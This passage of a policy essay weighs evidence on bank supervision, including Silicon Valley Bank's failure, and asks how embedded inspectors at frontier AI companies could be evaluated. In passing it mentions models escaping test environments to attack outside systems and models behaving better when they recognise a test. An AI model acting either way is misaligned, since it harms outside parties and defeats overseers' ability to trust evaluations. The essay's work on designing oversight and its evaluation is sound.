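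The study also left out companies with more than 7.5% of their assets in trading, because they were hard to compare with others. According to Tarullo's figures, trading assets made up about 16% of total assets at the five largest American bank holding companies in 2024. As a group, they would have been left out for this reason even if their size hadn't ruled them out.

A typical "closely supervised" company in this study got only about 480 hours a quarter from its Reserve Bank, roughly the work of one full-time employee. The study therefore compares about one full-time supervisor with about three fifths of one. It can't show what would happen if a whole team of supervisors left a giant bank.

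A researcher could still try to extrapolate, for example by assuming that the effect changes in a straight line with the logarithm of assets, $a$. If $\bar a$ is the average in the sample and $s$ its standard deviation, then

$$\text{standard error at }a=\text{standard error at }\bar a\times\sqrt{1+\left(\frac{a-\bar a}{s}\right)^2}$$

The largest American holding company in 2014 had $2.6 trillion in assets, which is 6.6 standard deviations above the average closely supervised company in the matched sample. The standard error at that size would be about 6.7 times as large as at the average. For the volatility of profits, the margin of error would be more than one percentage point either way, about twice the average volatility. Even this margin assumes that the straight-line relationship with size continues far beyond the sizes in the data.

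### Why the effect might change with size

Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that a company 10% larger needs only about 6% more resources for the same intensity of supervision. Yet supervisors' hours rise in proportion to size, because supervisors worry much more about trouble at large companies. A company with $1 trillion in assets would therefore get 100 times as many hours as one with $10 billion, although it would need only $100^{0.6}$, or about 16 times as many, to be supervised as intensely. Supervision of giant banks would then already be about six times as intense, and another hour may achieve little there. But the estimate comes mostly from much smaller companies, so applying it to giant banks is also an extrapolation.

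Complexity could offset these economies of scale. Checking whether a bank lends carefully differs greatly from judging how it uses derivatives to manage its risks, and Tarullo doubts that the average supervisor at a large bank has the expertise to spot hidden dangers there. He reports that the combined assets of the five largest holding companies more than tripled in real terms between 1999 and 2024. The number of OCC examiners grew by about 27% over the same period. If examiners can't follow what a bank is doing, extra hours of supervision may help very little. But losses can go unnoticed in more places at a complex bank, so a capable team could be more useful there than at a simple one.

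Large banks also have more political influence. A bank that resents its examiners can complain to senior officials or to a friendly member of Congress, and a bank like Wells Fargo, with branches in 40 states, has many members to approach. Tarullo argues that in normal times few voters or interest groups want stricter supervision, because most people care more about getting credit now than about a later crisis. In 2006, for example, members of both parties attacked proposed guidance that would have restrained lending on commercial property. Within a few years, more than 500 banks had failed, many after heavy losses on such loans. Such pressure could make the same number of supervisory hours less effective at a giant bank, though no study seems to have measured by how much.

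#### Failures that rescues hide

Governments often rescue large banks, so a study that counts failures can miss much of what supervision does there. If fatal trouble strikes a bank with probability $p$ and the government then rescues it with probability $r$, the recorded failure rate is

$$p\,(1-r)$$

Suppose closer supervision cuts $p$, the chance that a bank gets into trouble, from 10% to 5%, and the government rescues nine in ten of the banks in trouble. The recorded failure rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, so a study finds a benefit of half a percentage point instead of five. Supervision still halves the failure rate, but a researcher would need roughly ten times as many banks to detect the effect.

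In 2008 and 2009 the US Treasury put more than $200 billion of capital into hundreds of banks, including the largest. Tarullo thinks several very large banks might well have failed without government help. Counting every bank that took the money as a failure would overstate the number of failures, because many would have survived anyway. It would be better to estimate how much capital each bank would have had left without the help, although that estimate would depend on how the researcher thinks the crisis would have unfolded.

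Even when a large bank fails, the cost to the insurer can be a poor measure of the damage. Washington Mutual's collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history, but it cost the deposit insurance fund nothing, because JPMorgan Chase bought the bank and took on its deposits.

An expected rescue could also make supervision more valuable, because investors then do less to restrain the bank themselves.

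#### Results near the existing level

The amount of supervision matters as well as the size of the bank. Hirtle and Kovner warn in *Can I Speak to Your Supervisor?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024) that researchers estimated the benefits of supervision at the levels that prevailed at the time. They think a dramatic increase might well begin to slow banks' growth.

The same caution applies to large cuts, which could do more harm per hour lost than the estimates suggest. Supervision in 2026 is also becoming less like the supervision economists studied. For example, the August rule on matters requiring attention came with limits on supervisors' retrospective reviews, according to Sanneh's *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026).

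### Does it help to have examiners there all year?

None of the main studies isolates the effect of a permanent team. The Italian study measures visits by outside inspectors, and the thrifts near Little Rock lost supervisors who each covered many firms. *Lessons on supervisory effectiveness* reports that countries with robust, fairly intrusive on-site supervision were more resilient in the 2008 crisis. This is weak evidence for permanent teams, because those countries may have differed in many other ways, and on-site supervision can also mean regular visits.

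The best opportunity would be a case in which an agency withdrew a team or moved it to an office outside the bank. The OCC may soon provide one. Its head, Jonathan Gould, said on September 28, 2026, that he was limiting how many days examiners can spend at banks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). If the limits force some resident teams to spend much less time on site than others, researchers could compare the two groups of banks before and after the change. But other factors could confound the comparison, because the OCC changed its rules on examiners' demands only a month before the announcement and may choose the limits with each bank's condition in mind.

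Agencies could learn more by moving teams in a random order. Suppose they drew lots to choose four of the eight largest banks and moved those banks' examiners to a nearby office for two years, with the same powers and access to records. There are 70 ways to choose four banks from eight, so if the move had no effect, the probability that all four affected banks would have worse results than the other four would be 1 in 70, or 1.4%. The outcome could be how long a problem exists before examiners learn of it, but not bank failure. The trial could detect only a large and consistent effect, and it would measure the effect of having examiners in the building, not of having a dedicated team.

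Being permanently present might also make examiners less independent. In June 2026 Congress's audit office repeated its concern that the FDIC doesn't require case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate, according to Sanneh's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (2026). Tarullo accepts that some long-serving examiners come to think like bankers, but doubts that this explains supervisory failures in general.

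If the FDIC introduced rotation gradually, researchers could check whether new case managers find problems that their predecessors had missed, as new restaurant inspectors in Florida do. This would test the effect of familiarity without changing the amount of supervision. A new manager might miss things that an experienced one would notice, so the study would also need to track problems that came to light later.

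### Silicon Valley Bank

When researchers have no comparison group, they often turn to case studies. Silicon Valley Bank, the 16th-largest bank in the United States, failed in March 2023. It had more than $100 billion in assets, making it larger than every closely supervised company that Hirtle and colleagues could match, but far smaller than the country's biggest banks.

The bank had quadrupled in size within a few years and depended on technology companies and start-ups. Its deposits were 94% uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. It had invested much of that money in long-term bonds. Its securities had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would cut their value by about 6%. As rates rose in 2022, the bank removed its hedges against further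 increases, and for most of its last year it had no chief risk officer.

At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank reported $15 billion of equity. The rules let it leave $18 billion of bond losses out of its accounts as long as it didn't sell the bonds. At market prices, its equity was about −$3 billion. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold some bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, but regulators closed it before they could.

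Tarullo finds that supervisors concentrated on the bank's procedures for managing its cash needs and gave too little attention to its actual position. They seem not to have grasped how much it could lose if interest rates rose. When the bank's models gave worrying results, it changed the models' assumptions instead of its behaviour, and supervisors didn't react quickly or firmly. In July 2022 the bank fell short of a requirement to hold enough liquid assets for a month of stress, and supervisors took no action.

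The case shows that supervisors can miss an obvious danger at a large bank, but it provides little evidence about how often they do so or whether supervision works on average. Tarullo points out that reviews of failed banks provide no information about the banks that effective supervision saved. Hindsight also makes difficult decisions look foolish, and the officials who write the reviews choose which facts to include and may want to protect some colleagues or blame others.

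He nevertheless argues that the failure of three large banks in quick succession suggests that supervision isn't good enough. That is reasonable, but counting three separate failures of supervision is too many, because by his own account First Republic Bank might well have survived if Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank hadn't failed first. But the government also protected uninsured depositors at the failed banks and lent to other banks on generous terms, which may have prevented further failures that would have strengthened his case.

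It's also uncertain what better supervision would have achieved. The bank would probably have survived if supervisors had made it protect itself against rising rates early in 2022. If they had waited until the autumn, most of the losses would already have occurred, and forcing the bank to admit them might have started the run sooner.

### Following the steps from supervision to safety

Contribution analysis is a more systematic way to use this kind of evidence. An evaluator sets out each step by which supervision should work and checks whether it happened, instead of estimating supervision's total effect. *Lessons on supervisory effectiveness* traces the method to Mayne (2001) and describes how Hilbers and colleagues (2013) applied it to financial supervision. They advise supervisors to set specific goals for individual banks, write down how their actions should achieve them, and list other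 explanations for any improvement. The evidence should combine several measures and cover every stage, so that an evaluator can see where an intervention failed.

For interest-rate risk at Silicon Valley Bank, the steps might look like this:

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Supervisors recognise the danger | They underestimated it |
| They demand a correction in time | They were slow to act even on problems they had found |
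| The bank changes its behaviour | It changed its models' assumptions instead |
| The change makes the bank safer | The bank never got this far |

This shows where supervision failed. More hours could have helped with the first step if examiners had the right skills, but wouldn't have sped up senior officials' decisions.

The steps also limit how large the effect can be. Let $q_1$ to $q_4$ be the probabilities that each step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. The chance that the whole sequence succeeds is

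$$q_1\,q_2\,q_3\,q_4$$

If supervisors recognise 70% of serious dangers, demand a timely correction in 80% of those cases, get the bank to comply with 90% of those demands, and thereby prevent a failure half the time, then corrections prevent a failure in only about 25% of cases of serious danger, even though most of the individual steps usually succeed. If the bank would have made 40% of these corrections anyway, supervision is responsible for preventing a failure in only about 15% of cases.

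That last adjustment is the hardest because it again requires knowing what the bank would have done without supervision. An evaluator can look for clues in the bank's records. Supervisors probably deserve little credit for a correction that directors had already approved before examiners asked for it, but they deserve more for one that managers had rejected twice and then accepted a week after the examiners' demand. A giant bank may get many demands over several years, so an evaluator would have far more demands than failures to study.

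The study by Hirtle and colleagues shows why this work is needed even where a comparison group exists. Closely supervised companies were no more likely to have a risk committee or chief risk officer, and they didn't get significantly more demands from examiners or worse ratings. They may have resolved those demands faster, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervision may strengthen risk managers within a bank, but their data can't show whether it did.

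Contribution analysis is open to bias because the supervisors under review are often the people who know most about each step. They may remember the warnings they gave but not the problems they missed. An outside evaluator should therefore choose the cases, preferably at random and before anyone knows how they turned out, and interview bank staff as well as examiners.

The method can also miss deterrence. If a trader at a giant bank decides against a reckless bet because examiners work down the hall, the examiners find no problem and make no demand. An evaluator using this method would record no effect, although deterrence may be one of the main benefits of having a team there all year.

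## What could be learned about inspectors placed inside AI companies?

Lawmakers in Washington and California want to put permanent inspectors inside the companies that build the most advanced AI models. This would copy the part of bank supervision that economists know least about, since nobody has isolated the effect of keeping a team of inspectors inside a bank. But a new law could make inspection much easier to evaluate at AI companies than at banks if officials plan the evaluation before the first inspectors arrive.

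### The proposals

The main federal proposal is the SAFE AI Act. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce could block a model that seemed too dangerous. Three members of Congress announced an outline on November 19, 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Two rival bills, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would rely on independent verification organisations instead of government evaluators.

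California may move faster. On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would put state-assigned evaluators inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). The state's justice department is a co-sponsor, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026).

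Some companies have also volunteered to let evaluators in. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators desks, access badges and the right to publish key findings without the company's editorial control (Ough, 2026, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*). The heads of OpenAI and xAI expressed support within hours. Later that month, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) urged developers to start such assessments immediately. It recommends that evaluators have the same kind of access as employees, work continuously and publish detailed reports at least once a quarter.

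In *send them in*, Leicht argues for using outside organisations even if the government orders the inspections. He says the government lacks the expertise, officials may fight over who controls AI policy, and a company's staff would stop talking if government agents joined their chat channels. The outside evaluators would read logs, question executives and warn the government of trouble, but would have little authority of their own.

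The sponsors' announcement, the summary of the California bill and Leicht's essay don't cite bank supervision as evidence. Leicht's model from finance is FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Still, the comparison with banks is obvious, because the largest American banks already have examiners on site all year.

### Does the evidence from banks carry over?

The argument would be that resident examiners made banks safer, so they will make AI companies safer too. The first half already goes beyond the evidence. The main bank studies examined other changes in supervision:

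| What changed | Firms | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory hours | Holding companies with at least $1 billion in assets | Failure or a bad rating within a year |
| Extra attention to the largest companies in a district | Holding companies with less than $100 billion | Bad loans, volatility of profits |
| Time between examinations | Small, healthy banks | Profits, bad loans |
| Loss of almost all supervisors | Thrifts in one region in the 1980s | Risky lending |
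| An early federal examination in a crisis | Small state-chartered banks | Failure, lending |
| A surprise inspection | Small Italian mutual banks | Reported bad loans, lending |

AI companies would go from no resident inspectors to a team of them, so the closest case in the table is the thrifts, which went from normal supervision to almost none and took more risk. That is mildly encouraging for supporters of inspection, because the first inspectors at a company may achieve more than extra hours at a bank that examiners already know well. But the thrifts' supervisors were enforcing familiar standards for familiar kinds of loan, and inspectors at AI companies may not have comparable standards to enforce.

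Applying the result to AI companies assumes that inspectors there would know what to look for, since giving them more time won't help much if they can't recognise a dangerous model. A bank examiner can open a loan file and check whether the borrower is able to repay, but the equivalent check for AI is much less settled. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework because its evaluations of severe risks and its third-party audits rely on methods that don't exist yet.

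This objection is weaker for some of the work that Charnock and colleagues have in mind. They want evaluators to examine how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned, which roughly means that they pursue the goals their developers intend. Testing for alignment is a hard scientific problem, but an inspector doesn't need to solve it to find out whether a monitoring system is switched on or whether an agent can reach systems it doesn't need.

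Inspectors also need some way to make a company act. Bank examiners can lower a bank's rating, which is costly for the bank. Under the draft federal SAFE AI Act, evaluators' findings could lead the Commerce Secretary to block a model. Anthropic's evaluators can publish what they find, which may embarrass the company but doesn't oblige it to change anything. The evidence from banks is therefore more relevant to the draft Act than to Anthropic's voluntary scheme.

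Finally, the bank studies mostly measure losses to a bank, its lenders or its insurer. At AI companies, the main concern is harm to outsiders, such as when a model escapes a test environment and attacks another company's systems. Examiners who push a bank to avoid bad loans are partly asking for what its managers usually want already. An AI company has less reason to be careful on its own if an accident would mostly harm others. Inspectors might therefore achieve more than they do at banks, or they might meet more resistance.

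Together, the bank studies make it plausible that inspectors can change how a company behaves, but they provide no basis for predicting how much safer inspectors would make AI companies.

### What would be harder to measure than at banks?

The most obvious problem is the small number of companies. If six developers are large enough to need a resident team, and officials put teams into three of them at random, there are only 20 ways to choose the three. So even if all three did better than the other three, the probability of that by chance would be 1 in 20, or 5%. With five companies and teams in two of them, it would be 1 in 10.

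There is also no record of AI disasters comparable to the 160 years of data from which economists can estimate how often weak banks fail. Less serious incidents may be common enough to study. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. By the formula above for bank failures, a study needs about 70 incidents in total to detect a halving of their rate, so a few years of data might be enough if the companies' incidents were independent.

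The public learns of many incidents only because a company chooses to report them. The California bill would widen the definition of a reportable incident and require companies to report within 24 hours. It would also bring in evaluators, who would find incidents that the company had missed or kept quiet. So recorded incidents could easily double while actual incidents fell. It would help to start the new reporting rules at every company several months before any evaluators arrive, which would give researchers a baseline under the same definition.

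AI products also change much faster than bank loans. Researchers can follow a portfolio of mortgages for five years, but a five-year study of AI inspections would average over several generations of models and methods. Inspectors who are good at finding faults in this year's models may be bad at finding them in next year's. Researchers would need to report results every few months and keep testing whether those results still hold.

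### What would be easier?

Bank researchers struggle with selection bias because supervisors have spent decades sending people to weak banks. AI inspection has no such system yet, so lawmakers could decide from the start how to assign inspectors. That opportunity may not last long. The first companies to volunteer for inspection may be unusually careful or unusually worried, and either would distort a comparison with the rest. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. After that, every large developer may have some kind of outside review, leaving none to serve as a comparison.

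A single AI company also makes many decisions that evaluators can review separately. It may train several models, release a series of updates and give its internal agents new permissions every month. Researchers can compare these decisions within one company instead of comparing companies.

The biggest advantage of studying AI companies is that researchers can repeat a test on a copy of the same model, whereas they can't rerun 2008 for the same bank with stricter or more lenient examiners. A company can save a model before evaluators review it, make the changes they request, and then run the same tests on both versions. This comes close to observing both potential outcomes, $Y_i(1)$ with the review and $Y_i(0)$ without it.

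The saved version may differ from what the company would have released without the review, because its own staff might have found the fault the following week. The company might also have been more careful from the beginning because it expected a review, and both versions would then include that benefit. A test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in normal use, and a model that can recognise the test may behave better during it.

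### What could a law build in?

Economists have to learn about bank supervision from accidents such as an office move because nobody designed supervision so that its effects could be measured. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, argue that law should require ongoing evaluation of AI systems instead of occasional tests. Congress could also require ongoing evaluation of the inspectors.

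#### Start the teams in random order

There may not be enough qualified evaluators to staff every company at once. Leicht thinks that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is closest to being able to do the whole job, and that most others are far from ready. If some companies have to wait anyway, a lottery is a fair way to choose which ones.

Officials could place teams in six companies, one company every three months, in random order. The last team would start 15 months after the first, which is sooner than most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect. Each quarter, researchers would compare the companies that already had a team with those still waiting. There are 720 possible orders, so this test can be much more sensitive than a single split into two groups of three. If officials were especially worried about one company, they could send a team there first and draw lots for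 the other five, which leaves 120 possible orders.

Companies that know a team is coming may clean up beforehand, and companies may adopt what they learn from one another. Both would make the inspectors look less useful than they are. The design would still include only six companies, so it could detect only a large effect.

#### Draw lots for deeper reviews

Every release could get a standard review, and a lottery could decide which ones also get a much more thorough one. Officials could keep any release that looked dangerous out of the lottery and always review it in depth, but the results wouldn't then apply to those releases.

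Suppose six companies together make 120 significant updates a year, including updates to models they use only internally. Half of each company's updates get the deeper review. Separate testers, who don't know which updates got it, then examine every update equally thoroughly. If they find a serious fault in 30% of the updates that had only the standard review, a study would need about 120 updates in each group to detect a fall to 15% with the deeper review. That would take two years, which is slow for AI but much faster than waiting for disasters.

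A company that fixes a fault in one update will probably fix it in the next one too, whether or not evaluators review that one in depth. The lottery would therefore understate the total benefit of deep reviews.

#### Fix the outcomes in advance

Before the first team of inspectors arrives, officials should publish the outcomes they will use to judge it. These could include the share of serious faults still present at release, the time companies take to fix them, and the number of days that inspection delays a release. Otherwise supporters and opponents can each wait for the results and cite whichever measure suits their case.

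It would also help to know what the company would have done without the evaluators. Before each review, the company could deposit a sealed record of the faults it already knew about and how it planned to fix them. Researchers could later give the evaluators less credit for those corrections. A company might list every fault it could think of to make the evaluators look useless, so each entry should include specific evidence and a date for the repair.

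#### Plant known faults

Officials can't tell from inspectors' findings alone how many faults the inspectors miss. They could estimate this by planting faults, such as a disabled log or an agent with excessive permissions, in isolated copies of a company's systems. If inspectors find 12 of 20 planted faults, their estimated detection rate is 60%. If they also find 30 real faults, the best estimate of the total number of real faults is $30/0.6=50$.

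With only 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 36% to 81%, so the number of real faults could be between 37 and 83. The calculation also assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. They may well be easier to find, because people can plant only the kinds of fault they have already thought of, and in that case the calculation underestimates the number of real faults.

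Repeating the exercise would also test for capture. Leicht accepts that evaluators may become too friendly with the companies they work in, and suggests rotating them. If a team's detection rate fell after two years inside the same company while new arrivals still found most of the planted faults, that would be good evidence for rotation. A high detection rate wouldn't rule out capture, though, because a friendly inspector might find a fault and agree not to report it.

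#### Let outsiders check

*The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that much of the current federal process for AI safety is confidential. The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026). AI companies usually choose their private evaluators, so *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes an independent body to provide accreditation and funding.

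A law could require companies to keep old versions of their models, the logs and the evaluators' reports, and to let approved researchers use them in a secure facility. Researchers could rerun a test years later with better methods. Publishing the evaluators' conclusions every quarter, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, would be useful but wouldn't let anyone check those conclusions.

### How much evidence should come first?

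Supporters of quick action argue that there's no time to wait for good evidence. Leicht would still prefer to let policy develop gradually in response to events, but he thinks this "requires time between surprises" and that the government is running out of that time. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said when announcing the state's recommendations that California "isn't waiting until it is too late". Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month delay the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act.

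Mowshowitz goes further and endorses a second Californian bill, SB 27, which could limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research. He writes that he wouldn't have supported such a bill a year earlier, because he would have worried that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the danger is close enough to justify that risk.

On the other side, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that the framework it reviewed looks like a list of obligations, but some have to come before others. A government that requires an audit before anyone knows how to do one may get paperwork instead of safety. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would set up a federal testing program to give lawmakers data, so that regulatory decisions rest on "empirical testing". These are reasons to gather evidence before settling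 on permanent rules, but not to leave the companies alone in the meantime.

The two sides disagree less about inspectors than about stricter measures. Leicht warns that hasty policies could do more harm than good, and he favours inspectors partly because they commit the government to little. The less a measure costs, the less evidence it needs. A measure that costs $c$ a year and brings a benefit of $b$ a year if it works is worth trying when the probability that it works is greater than $c/b$.

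Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an AI accident that would cost $100 billion, and that effective inspectors would prevent a quarter of such accidents. Effective inspectors would then save an average of $0.25\times0.02\times100=0.5$ billion dollars a year. If they cost $100 million a year, inspectors are worth trying as long as they have more than a 20% chance of being effective. But if a limit on AI research cost $2 billion a year in lost progress, it would have to prevent every one of these accidents to break even. The bank studies might reasonably persuade someone that inspectors have a better than 20% chance of being effective, but they provide no evidence on whether a limit on research would prevent enough accidents to justify its cost.

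These numbers are invented. People who think a catastrophe is likely would use much larger ones, which could justify the limit as well. The calculation also leaves out false reassurance. If inspectors miss a serious fault and the government trusts a model because the inspectors approved it, inspection could make an accident more likely. That is a good reason to plant faults in the first few months, before officials start to rely on that approval.
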